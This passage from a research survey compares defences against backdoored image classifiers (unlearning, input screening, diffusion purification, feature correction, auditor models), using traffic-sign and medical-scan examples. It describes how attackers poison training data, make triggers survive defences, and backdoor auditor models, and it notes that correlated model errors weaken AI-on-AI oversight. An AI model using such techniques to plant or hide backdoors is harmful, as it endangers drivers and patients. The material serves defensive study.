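Simply alternating between the two steps worked poorly. When Zeng and colleagues tried it with a standard search for shared patterns, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and it varied widely over 20 runs. One reason is that an ordinary weight update treats δ as fixed, although the most damaging pattern changes whenever the weights do. This would matter less if every search found the worst pattern exactly, but in practice searches stop early. I-BAU therefore uses a gradient with two parts:

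∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

Here H is the average loss from the formula above. The first part is the effect of changing the weights while the pattern stays the same, and the second is the effect of the pattern shifting in response.

Measuring that shift directly would mean repeating the search for every small change in the weights. I-BAU instead calculates it from the condition that the loss is level with respect to δ at its peak. When the weights change slightly, the peak moves by an amount determined by the curvature of the loss. The gradient is called implicit because the level condition gives the shift without retracing the search. The result is approximate because the search does not quite reach the peak.

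I-BAU does not rely on one class standing out as the attacker's target. In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the model assign images from each class to the next class. Neural Cleanse left this backdoor with an ASR of 83%, while I-BAU reduced it to 10% but lowered clean accuracy by six points. In the single-target tests, I-BAU took about seven seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, compared with over six minutes for Neural Cleanse.

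### Shared adversarial examples

Training against every pattern that misleads a model does more than remove a backdoor. It also tries to correct weaknesses that have nothing to do with the trigger, and this tends to reduce clean accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, narrowed the target by keeping a copy of the original backdoored model for comparison. Their method, SAU, distinguishes three kinds of image that mislead the model under repair:

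- The original model gives the same wrong answer.
- The original model gives the correct answer.
- The original model gives a different wrong answer.

Only the first kind can include a working trigger. If a sticker makes the original model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the attack still works after repair, the repaired model must also classify it as a speed-limit sign. The other two kinds are ordinary errors, which SAU does not try to correct.

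For each clean image, SAU searches for noise that misleads both models and keeps their predictions similar. It then trains the model under repair on the usual clean loss plus

−log(1 − p)

where p is its confidence in the wrong class that the original model chose for the noisy image. The penalty is large when the model confidently repeats the original's mistake. If the noise does not mislead the original model, there is no penalty.

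Wei and colleagues tested the search and the penalty separately on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives their results, as percentages, for a blended trigger.

| Search | Training on the noisy images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Penalise the shared answer | 0.02 | 51.5 |
| Shared | Require the correct answer | 1.8 | 38.4 |
| Ordinary | Penalise the shared answer | 69.2 | 53.2 |
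| Ordinary | Require the correct answer | 38.0 | 46.4 |

The shared search accounts for most of the drop in ASR, and the narrower penalty preserves clean accuracy. But the penalty discourages only one wrong answer and does not require the correct one. In the main test with this trigger, SAU cut the ASR to 0.06%, but the model classified only 25% of triggered images correctly, about half its accuracy on clean images. A repaired sign reader could misread the stickered stop sign as a warning sign instead of a speed-limit sign, which might be no safer.

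### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

Zhu and colleagues argue that I-BAU and SAU correct the model's answers without removing what it learned about the trigger. In June 2026 they proposed treating repair as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but the defender wants the network to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

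Zhu and colleagues describe the model as learning three tasks in sequence: the normal task, the backdoor and the unlearning. But poisoned training teaches the first two together, so they trained models on those two separately, in either order, and got similar clean accuracy and attack success rate.

Their analysis approximates the network as linear in its weights, so that a change in weights from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the output on an image x by

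∇f(x) · (θ₂ − θ₁)

Forgetting is the squared size of this change, summed over the images of the old task. To restore a clean model, the unlearning step has to cancel the weight change that the backdoor caused without affecting the output on clean images. For example, if the clean weights were (5, 0) and the backdoor moved them to (5, 3), the ideal step would be (0, −3). A step of (−1, −3) would also remove the backdoor, but it would damage the normal task.

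It follows that a good training image should mislead the backdoored model but still look correct to a clean one. A stop sign with the real sticker meets both conditions. Heavy noise may meet only the first, because it can also hide the features that make the sign a stop sign. The defender has no clean model to check against, so the new method, BI-BAU, uses the model under repair as a running estimate of one. It alternates between two steps:

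1. Search for noise that misleads the original backdoored model, while the model under repair still gives nearly the same answer as for the clean image. The search also favours noise that shifts the image's internal features in the direction the backdoor seems to use.
2. Train on clean and noisy images with their correct labels. Penalise changes to weights that matter for clean images, and encourage changes to weights that matter for the noisy ones.

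Zhu and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and seven on German traffic signs. Each defence had 5% of the training data. The table gives averages in per cent for the version of BI-BAU that is not given the target class.

| Images | ASR before repair | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 33.8 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
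| Tiny ImageNet | 99.4 | 46.5 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 47.2 | 41.1 |
| German signs | 86.8 | 39.9 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 96.7 | 93.9 |

(For BI-BAU on Tiny ImageNet, the paper gives averages of 1.9% and 39.8%, which do not match its results for the individual attacks. The table uses the individual results.)

Zhu and colleagues also ran an ideal repair with the real trigger to see how much of the lost accuracy comes from guessing the trigger wrongly. Across ten attacks, it still lowered clean accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and nine on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect trigger search would not prevent all the loss on those datasets. On German signs, it raised clean accuracy by nearly two points.

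The evidence that BI-BAU removes the backdoor more deeply than SAU is mixed. When an attacker briefly retrained the repaired CIFAR-10 models with a few poisoned images, the average ASR rose to 78% after SAU but only 12% after BI-BAU, close to the 10% after the ideal repair. Zhu and colleagues also measured how closely the repaired models' internal signals resembled those of the backdoored model. A clean model scores about 0.12 on this measure. SAU averaged 0.12 and BI-BAU 0.11, so the measure doesn't reflect the large difference in how easily the backdoor returned.

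A more practical problem is that Zhu and colleagues chose BI-BAU's settings according to the attack, and a hospital with a suspect model would not know which values to use. The setting k controls how far the noise may interfere with an image's normal features. They used 0.8 for most attacks but 0.2 for four of the hardest, and also changed the learning rate. Raising k generally improves clean accuracy but leaves more of the backdoor, as with λ in D3.

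### Triggers outside the search

I-BAU looks for one pattern that works on all images, so an input-dependent trigger should be difficult for it, but the evidence conflicts. Wei and colleagues tested the input-dependent backdoor of Nguyen and Tran on CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 63% after I-BAU and 1% after SAU, which computes noise for each image. Zhu and colleagues measured 4% after I-BAU and 7% after SAU for the same backdoor and dataset. Both groups used the same type of network and 5% of the training data, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the set-up that a defender could easily get wrong.

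SAU's search also limited the change in each pixel value to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the largest change from a trigger that warps the image averaged 0.17, and SAU removed the backdoor. In Tiny ImageNet it averaged 0.35, and SAU failed. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the limit, but that may be only part of the explanation, because a white square also exceeds the limit on most images and SAU removed that backdoor. A higher limit would cover more triggers but could also allow noise that hides the real object.

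Larger images could make this worse, and there is little evidence about them. Zhu and colleagues list an input size of 32 by 32 pixels for all three datasets in the table. An X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 times as many pixels, and a small trigger could occupy a tiny part of it. Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU on a CLIP model that classified ImageNet photographs, but that repair used 50,000 image-text pairs, and few clinics could vouch for that many.

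With too little clean data, inversion may not find a usable trigger. Zeng and colleagues reduced the clean set for a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a watermark. Before repair, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an attack success rate of almost 100%.

| Clean images | ASR, Neural Cleanse (%) | ASR, I-BAU (%) | Clean accuracy, I-BAU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 82.2 |
| 500 | 25.7 | 5.2 | 80.1 |
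| 100 | 99.9 | 4.0 | 76.9 |

I-BAU still removed the backdoor with ten images per class, but clean accuracy fell by eight points. The test covered only one trigger on one model, so a clinic with 100 trusted scans can't assume it would get the same result.

### Triggers that resemble real features

Unlearning assumes that adding the pattern does not change the correct label. This holds for a sticker on a stop sign. But if inversion returns a red ring with a number in it as the pattern for "speed limit", unlearning would train the model to ignore the features that identify a speed-limit sign. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning disproportionately damaged the target class.

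An attacker can create this confusion on purpose. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) designed a clean-label attack that needs to alter only 0.05% of the training set and whose trigger exaggerates features of the target class. They found that attempts to remove the trigger damaged clean accuracy first, because the model relies on similar features to recognise the class. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Zhu and colleagues, I-BAU left this attack with an ASR of 99.7%. BI-BAU reduced it to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 82.3%. When Zhu and colleagues built backdoors to blend with the target class, BI-BAU kept the ASR below 10%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 17 points.

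The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Suppose surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious moles before removing them, so the marks appear more often in photographs of malignant moles than of benign ones. A model trained on these photographs may learn to associate ink with cancer. Trigger inversion could then find an ink-like pattern that makes the model classify almost any mole as malignant.

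Unlearning the ink would probably be right in this case, since drawing a mark on a harmless mole does not make it cancerous. Accuracy on the hospital's own photographs might still fall, because the marks do help predict cancer there, and the hospital could mistake a useful correction for damage. It is more dangerous to unlearn a real sign of disease. If the recovered pattern looks like the irregular dark border of a melanoma, stamping it on harmless moles and keeping the label "benign" would train the model to overlook that sign.

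The hospital cannot tell from the weights and the ASR which case applies. A dermatologist could judge whether a recovered pattern should affect the diagnosis before anyone trains on it. This is harder with SAU and BI-BAU because they generate new noise for every image, so there is no single pattern to inspect. With these methods, the hospital would have to compare the repaired model's accuracy on cancers with and without ink marks, which may take more labelled photographs than a small clean set contains.

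## Screening and correcting inputs while the model runs

An owner who cannot change the weights, or does not fully trust a repair, can use a runtime defence to reject suspicious images or to try to recover the answer the model would have given without the trigger. Recovering the answer is harder than detecting that something is wrong, because the defence has to cancel the trigger's effect while keeping whatever the model needs to recognise the sign or the disease.

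Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, argue that a car needs a defence that recovers the correct prediction. If the defence discards a picture of a stop sign because of a sticker, the car still has to do something at the junction, and ignoring the sign is as dangerous as misreading it. The car could slow down or stop, but it can't do that at every false alarm. A clinic can usually refer a flagged scan to a radiologist, because the decision can wait. This is harder in an emergency, or in a clinic that bought the model because it had too few radiologists.

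Researchers judge recovery by accuracy on triggered images, the share that the model assigns to their true class, because the attack success rate (ASR) also falls when the model gives a wrong answer other than the attacker's target.

### Overlaying other images

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *STRIP*, is the classic method of rejection. It relies on the fact that a strong trigger keeps working when another picture is mixed into the image. The defence blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, runs the model on every blend and calculates the average entropy of the predictions:

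H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. A prediction has an entropy of 0 if the model is certain and 1 bit if it is split evenly between two classes. When the defence blends a clean stop sign with other signs, the model tends to hesitate. With the sticker on the sign, it keeps answering "speed limit" with near certainty, and STRIP flags the image because H is too low. (Strictly, the formula measures how confident the model is about each blend, and does not check that all the blends get the same answer.)

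The owner sets the threshold from clean images alone by fitting a bell curve to their entropies and choosing a false-alarm rate. For a classifier of German traffic signs, the mean was 0.53 bits and the standard deviation 0.19. A false-alarm rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.081 bits, the entropy of a prediction that gives 99% to one class and 1% to another. At this threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered signs in the test. Ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. STRIP needs the model's probabilities but not its weights. It also caught a cartoon spread faintly over the whole image, a kind of trigger that trigger inversion often misses.

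STRIP did much worse in later tests. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) allowed it a 5% false-alarm rate, and it still missed 90% of German traffic signs with a Post-it note and 98% of signs with a colour filter over the whole picture. It also missed 98% of handwritten digits when the trigger made the model assign each digit to the next class.

STRIP fails on digits because the attacker's answer depends on what the image shows, so blending in another digit disturbs that answer too. Triggers that work only on certain classes cause the same problem, and Gao and colleagues exclude them from the attacks STRIP is meant to stop. The Post-it result is harder to explain, because that trigger had a single target class and worked on every kind of sign. Blending may have faded the note until the model no longer reacted to it. An attacker could also train the model to produce similar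 entropies for triggered and clean images, an adaptive attack that Gao and colleagues call entropy manipulation.

Abbasi and colleagues describe SentiNet, a detector that finds the part of the image that most influences the prediction and tests whether it has the same influence on other images. TeCo applies common distortions such as blur and checks whether the prediction changes in an unusual order. It needs no clean images and uses only the predicted label, so it would suit a clinic whose vendor returns a diagnosis without probabilities.

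### Shrinking the image

The simplest way to correct an input is to move the trigger. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that moving a small square trigger by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. Their defence, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds a black border of random width on each side. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of three attacks from at least 95% to below 5%, but lowered clean accuracy by about three to four percentage points. Mirroring the image also worked, except against a symmetrical trigger.

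An attacker can prepare for ShrinkPad by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training, which raised the ASR under ShrinkPad to between 91% and 100%. Li and colleagues also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, but the prepared one succeeded on all of them. A sticker on a real sign has to work at many sizes and positions, so an attacker whose sticker does so has probably defeated ShrinkPad as well. In a hospital archive, where an attacker can put an identical mark in every file, ShrinkPad may work against an attacker who did not expect it.

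Blurring and compression work on a similar principle, but when Khan and colleagues tested such alterations on medical models, the trigger often still worked.

### Masking a region and filling it in

If the trigger is a patch, the defence can try to cut out only the patch. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) cites Februus (2020) as an early example. Februus removes suspicious regions and fills the gaps with plausible content (inpainting).

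*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defense that needs only the model's predicted labels. TRIM divides the image into regions with a general segmentation model, then replaces one region at a time and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, TRIM flags the region. It then removes all the flagged regions from the original image together and runs the classifier once more to get the final prediction.

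On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average attack success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. The triggers in that test were three by three pixels, so it provides little evidence about triggers that cover a whole image. An input-dependent trigger still worked on 16% of images. If a sign carries two triggers, removing one may not change the prediction, because the other still controls it. TRIM worked well on the one pair tested, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not claim that this would hold in general.

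The more serious problem is that real evidence can meet TRIM's definition of a trigger. If a scan shows one small tumour, filling in that region changes the prediction from "tumour" to "normal", so TRIM would mark the tumour as suspicious and remove it. Because removing the main object can change a prediction, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy exclude any region that covers more than a quarter of the image. This exclusion protects a dog that fills a photograph, but not a small nodule in a chest X-ray or a pedestrian 80 metres away.

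### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Cutting out a patch cannot remove a trigger that covers the whole image, so several defences rebuild the entire image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained by removing noise. They first blur the image or add noise to break up the trigger, and then use the generator to restore the image.

The generator may restore the wrong thing. SemPurify, a method from October 2026 by Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, tries to prevent this by recording what the image shows before damaging it. It works in three steps:

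1. An image-tagging model produces a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a more detailed numerical description.
2. A simple operation such as blurring disrupts the trigger.
3. A diffusion model restores the blurred picture, using the tags and the description as guidance.

This works only if the trigger does not also mislead the tagger. In one example, a backdoored classifier labelled a church "dog", but none of the tags related to dogs. SemPurify assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the tagging model. The numerical description seems to contribute more than the tags. For the four attacks with readable comparisons, clean accuracy on a set of photographs fell to between 57% and 71% with tags alone, against 73% to 84% with the description alone.

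Yu and colleagues compared six methods on German traffic signs with five kinds of trigger. BDMAE masks suspicious regions and restores them, while ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox use diffusion models. The table gives averages as percentages. The times are for larger photographs (256 by 256 pixels) on a data-centre graphics processor.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered signs | Seconds per image |
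|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 99.8 | 5.9 | – |
| ShrinkPad | 51.4 | 8.5 | 44.7 | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 97.3 | 26.2 | 65.7 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 81.3 | 6.8 | 75.3 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 94.8 | 13.6 | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 51.9 | 5.3 | 47.0 | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 90.8 | 2.4 | 85.8 | 0.51 |

DataElixir stopped most attacks but recovered only a third of the triggered signs. BDMAE cut the attack success rate of small patches to 0.3%, but a cartoon blended faintly over the sign still succeeded 98% of the time. SemPurify had the best balance. Its weakest result was against a warping trigger, where it recovered 77.5% of triggered signs and clean accuracy fell to 81.6%.

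SemPurify also changes every clean image, since it does not distinguish images that contain a trigger from those that don't. Its clean accuracy averaged 90.8%, so errors on ordinary signs rose from about 2% to 9%. If stickered signs are very rare, a car would misread far more signs because of this defence than because of the backdoor.

An attacker can also optimise the trigger to be hard to remove. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) used DataElixir to clean data that contained a nearly invisible trigger, and the attack success rate on small photographs fell only from 98% to 78%.

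### What restoration may erase

None of these cleaning tests used medical scans, but a study of a different kind of restoration gives some idea of the risk. In *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026) started with detailed brain scans of 29 people, in which an expert had marked 2,597 lesions. They blurred the scans in one direction to imitate the thick slices common in hospitals, restored the detail with three methods, and ran lesion-finding software on the results.

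Even after the best restoration, the software missed 24% of the lesions it had found in the original scans when the slices were 3 millimetres thick, and 38% when they were 5 millimetres thick. Most of the missed lesions were small. The restored scans were better than the blurred ones, so the losses came from blurring that the restoration could not undo. ZIP and SemPurify blur the image on purpose, so they could cause similar losses, though they may blur it less or restore it better.

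Restoration can also add false structures to a scan. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, point out that doctors can often recognise an ordinary imaging artefact as an error, but a structure invented by a generator may look like part of the patient's body. Khodakarami and colleagues found few invented lesions, so erasure seems to be the greater danger for small lesions. In any case, a radiologist should read the original scan, and only the model should receive the cleaned copy.

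The same problem affects distant objects on the road. A pedestrian who occupies a few dozen pixels has little detail, and blurring can make that person resemble the background. The traffic-sign tests do not measure this because each image is a close crop of one sign.

Cleaning only suspicious images can limit the damage. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly a separate model reconstructs a brain scan and applies diffusion only if the error is high. Clean accuracy was 97.7%, and accuracy under a strong attack rose from 49.5% to 87.3%. But these attacks were adversarial examples. A backdoor trigger such as a small, clean-looking patch might not raise the reconstruction error enough, and it would then reach the model unchanged.

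### Subtracting the trigger inside the network

Ahlers and colleagues correct the model's internal signals and leave the image alone. Their method, FIRE, assumes that a trigger shifts these signals in roughly the same direction for every image. If the owner had N images both with and without the trigger, the average shift after layer ℓ would be

b = (1/N) · Σ [ h(xᵢ with trigger) − h(xᵢ) ]

where h(x) is the network's description of image x at that layer. FIRE subtracts this shift and passes the result through the remaining layers:

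h_corrected = h(x) − α · b

The strength α is normally 1. If the trigger typically adds (0, 4) to a layer's output, subtracting that amount changes the output for a stickered sign from (3, 6) to (3, 2), and the rest of the network processes it as an ordinary sign.

A defender in the field has no such pairs. FIRE therefore needs a stream of images that some other detector has already flagged, and estimates the shift as

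b = λ · (μ_flagged − μ_clean) + (1 − λ) · (μ_flagged − μ_altered)

Each μ is an average of h. The first difference compares the flagged images with about 100 clean ones. The second compares them with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, on the assumption that these changes weaken the trigger more than the real object. Ahlers and colleagues set λ to 0.5. FIRE updates the estimate with every flagged image. It tries the correction at five layers, from earliest to latest, and returns the first answer that differs from the original.

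The table shows percentage accuracy on triggered German traffic signs. It leaves out one attack for which the backdoored model had not trained properly.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, no defence | FIRE, 100 known pairs | FIRE, 1st flagged sign | FIRE, 10th flagged sign | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 96.1 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 6.3 |
| Blended picture | 97.1 | 95.6 | 34.6 | 61.9 | 31.3 |
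| Reduced colour depth | 96.8 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 69.9 |
| Frequency pattern | 98.1 | 97.9 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 67.6 |
| Input-dependent | 97.5 | 84.1 | 71.2 | 61.9 | 50.4 |
| Warp | 96.8 | 96.1 | 20.3 | 42.3 | 31.3 |

The column for known pairs supports the main assumption, since a single direction accounts for most of the trigger's effect. The weakest case, the input-dependent trigger, reached 84.1%. But these figures use the best layer for each attack, which an owner could not identify without knowing the right answers. In the realistic setting, the weakest case was the warp, where FIRE got more than half the signs wrong at the tenth flagged image. Ahlers and colleagues describe FIRE as improving as the stream continues. It did so in every test on CIFAR-10, but on the German signs, accuracy was lower at the tenth image than at the first for three of these six triggers.

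The comparison with ZIP is also unreliable. Ahlers and colleagues measured 6% accuracy for ZIP on signs with a small patch, while Yu and colleagues measured 88%. The two groups used different networks and patches, and may have configured ZIP differently. Owners would have to test either defence on their own model before relying on it.

FIRE can also turn a false alarm into a wrong answer. If the detector flags a clean sign, the model's original answer is probably right, but FIRE looks for a correction that changes it. Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which a fifth of the flagged images were clean. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on the triggered images fell only from 72.8% to 68.5% at the tenth position in the stream, but they do not report what happened to the clean images.

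Models that write sentences about an image need other runtime defences. Yang and colleagues tested two recent ones, PurMM and CleanSight, on a backdoored LLaVA model. The TrojVLM attack still succeeded 50% of the time against PurMM and 12% of the time against CleanSight.

### Delay and false alarms

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image after a set-up of about 0.2 seconds, which would be fast enough, but it was measured on a data-centre processor that is faster than most car computers. SemPurify takes 0.51 seconds, or about 15 frames, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres. The same car would travel more than 200 metres before DataElixir finished. TRIM needs 5.9 seconds to fill in one region with a diffusion model, or 0.02 seconds with a simpler method. A photograph contained about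 50 regions, so checking them one after another would take at least a second even with the simpler method, though TRIM can skip regions that resemble ones it has already checked.

Most clinics could tolerate any of these delays. At 15 seconds each, 200 scans would need 50 minutes of computing a day.

The two settings differ even more in false alarms. The table assumes one check per frame in the car and one per scan in the clinic, with no attack under way.

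| False-alarm rate | Car, 30 frames a second | Clinic, 200 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 an hour | 10 a day |
| 1% | 1,080 an hour | 2 a day |
| 0.1% | 108 an hour | 1 every 5 days |

A radiologist can read two extra scans a day when a detector flags them, but a car cannot brake for 1,080 alarms an hour. A detector that checks every object in the frame separately would raise even more.

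To limit false alarms to one an hour, the car would need a rate of one in 108,000. STRIP's usual way of setting the threshold cannot reach this. With the mean and standard deviation for the German signs, the bell curve would put the threshold at about −0.28 bits, but entropy is never negative, so the lowest rate this method allows is about 0.26%, or some 285 false alarms an hour. The owner could instead set the threshold just below the lowest entropy seen on clean signs, but testing 2,000 clean signs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of 0.15%, or about 160 an hour.

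### Checks across several frames

A car's camera captures the same sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the car can wait for several alarms before reacting. If false alarms were independent across frames, a rate of 1% per frame would produce three in a row about once in a million frames. At 30 frames per second, that is about once in nine hours of driving, and waiting for three frames takes a tenth of a second.

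Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so if low sun or a dirty sign causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 1,080 false alarms an hour come in about 216 runs, with an average length of five frames. About 138 of these runs last at least three frames, so the rule removes only about a third of the separate incidents.

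A detector that misses a trigger sticker on a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next, because the sticker, the sign and the light have hardly changed. Taking a majority vote over the model's answers across frames does not help if the trigger works in every frame, because every answer will be the attacker's class.

Repeated views are more useful against triggers that work only from some distances or angles. If the model reads the same sign as "stop" from 60 metres and as "speed limit" from 30, the change is suspicious, and the car can treat the sign as unread and fall back to a safe action. But the first reading may have been an ordinary error at long range, so this check also produces false alarms.

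FIRE gains less from repeated frames of one sign than from the stream of different images used in its tests. Averaging over many signs leaves mainly what they have in common, which is the trigger. Ten frames of one stop sign arrive in a third of a second, but their average also keeps the features of the stop sign, and subtracting it could remove the evidence the model needs. Cars in a fleet could avoid this by sharing flagged images of different signs, but only after the attacker had used the trigger in several places.

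## Second models, other sensors, fallback and human review

A backdoored model can give the same wrong answer in every frame that shows the trigger, so running it on more of those frames adds little. A second model, another sensor or a human reviewer can help more. How much they help depends on whether they share the model's fault and on what the car or clinic does when they disagree with the model.

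### A hardened copy of the same model

In NNoculation, a 2020 design, Veldanda and colleagues run the suspect model beside a hardened copy of itself. To make the copy, they retrain the model on clean images in which random values replace 10% to 60% of the pixels. They use the highest learning rate that keeps clean accuracy within three points of the original. With a Post-it trigger on German traffic signs, the attack succeeded 13% of the time against the copy, compared with almost 100% against the original.

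When the two models disagree, the system uses the copy's answer and sets the image aside. After 200 such images, Veldanda and colleagues train an image generator to make clean images resemble the ones set aside. If most of those contain the trigger, the generator learns to add it to clean images whose correct labels the owner already knows. Retraining both models on the generated images cut the Post-it backdoor's ASR to zero and the ASR of every other backdoor in the main tests to below 4%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average. When an attacker held back one of three triggers until after this repair, a second round removed that trigger's backdoor too.

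The main tests assume that one input in five contains the trigger. In a face-recognition test, the method worked well once the share exceeded about 4%, which is far more than a car would meet. On the German signs, the two models' clean accuracies differ by 2.6 points, so they must disagree on at least 256 of every 10,000 clean signs. If one sign in 10,000 has a sticker, the first 200 images set aside will contain less than one sticker on average, and the generator will learn to imitate ordinary errors. An attacker who wants to cause one crash needs the trigger only once, so Veldanda and colleagues' argument that an attacker gains little by using it rarely holds for average accuracy but not for this case.

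### A vision-language model as auditor

A hardened copy inherits most of its weights from the suspect model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, instead use a separate vision-language model, usually CLIP, to check each prediction. Their method, PRISM, needs no clean set and no access to the suspect model's weights. It calculates a margin:

Δ = exp( S(ŷ) − highest S of any other class )

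ŷ is the suspect model's answer and S is the auditor's score for a class. PRISM accepts the suspect model's answer if Δ is above a threshold, roughly the usual margin for that class minus two standard deviations, with a correction for skewed distributions. Otherwise it uses the auditor's answer.

Suppose the suspect model classifies a stickered stop sign as "speed limit", while the auditor scores "speed limit" at 0.2 and "stop" at 0.3. The margin is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If speed-limit signs normally have a margin of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 and PRISM rejects the classification.

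A model that classifies poorly can still be useful for checking another model's answers, because the threshold depends on what is normal for each class. CLIP alone recognised only 25% of the German signs, but PRISM reduced the ASR of three attacks on them to between 0% and 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 5.9 points. PRISM also builds up an average image description for each class from the answers it accepts. Without these averages, clean accuracy on the signs fell much more. On CIFAR-10, PRISM cut the average ASR of eleven attacks from 96% to 0.8%. Each image took 12.5 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, so the check could keep up with a camera if the car had similar hardware.

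An attacker can also target the auditor. Writing the name of the target class on the image misled CLIP on its own 60% of the time and PRISM 16% of the time. An attacker can easily make a sticker with words on it. When Xu and colleagues gave the auditor a backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the suspect model's, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. With a different trigger or a different target class, it stayed below 1%.

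This is a problem for clinics, because a specialised medical auditor may be no more trustworthy than the model it checks. Xu and colleagues tested this on tissue images with QuiltNet, a pathology model, after adding the same backdoor to it. They also tried having CLIP audit QuiltNet before QuiltNet audited the diagnostic model. The table gives percentages.

| Auditor | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
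| None | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| CLIP | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Backdoored QuiltNet | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| CLIP, then QuiltNet | 95.8 | 4.5 |

The chain works only if CLIP is clean. Even then, errors on clean images rise from 1.3% to 4.2%, so a clinic might prefer to send rejected images to a pathologist instead of accepting the auditor's answer.

### Monitoring disagreement in hospitals

MEDLEY, a framework for medical AI, runs several models on the same patient and shows the clinician where they differ. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) tested it with more than 30 language models on 12 invented written cases. The share of models that agreed on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48% to 95%, and a run took minutes. The test did not include medical images or backdoors.

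Abtahi later proposed using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. For a pneumonia detector, the hospital would run the current version alongside the two previous versions and models from other vendors. It would record how often they normally disagree, then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients. If one vendor's model disagrees with all the others, that model may be poisoned. If current models from several vendors agree with each other but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

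The proposal works only if a hospital looks for disagreements in the right group. Suppose one reads 6,000 scans a month and its models disagree on about 240 of them, or 4%, with chance shifting that total by about 15 either way. Five extra disagreements from a backdoor would not stand out. If all five fell in a group with 100 scans a month, disagreements there would rise from about four to nine, which staff might notice. But a hospital that watches dozens of groups will see similar rises by chance. Abtahi describes MEDLEY as unvalidated for this purpose and leaves its computing needs, number of alerts and false-alarm rate to future research. Comparing a model with its older versions also fails if they already contained the backdoor.

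### Why two models may count as one

Suppose 10,000 hospitals each buy two models and use one to check the other. If 1% of models are backdoored, the first model is backdoored at 100 hospitals. If the two models have unrelated suppliers and training data, the second is also backdoored at only 1 of those 100. If both were trained on the same public archive, and there is an 80% chance that poison affecting one also affected the other, both are backdoored at 80 of the 100. The second model then offers protection at 20 hospitals instead of 99. Unrelated models are also unlikely to share both a trigger and a target class, the only combination that defeated PRISM in the backdoored-auditor test.

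Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee this independence. Abtahi describes a scenario in which one poisoned base model reaches 50 to 200 institutions, and each adapts it for local use. Two products with different brand names could both derive from that model.

Most of the evidence on whether models make similar errors comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations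 of 0.74 to 0.82.

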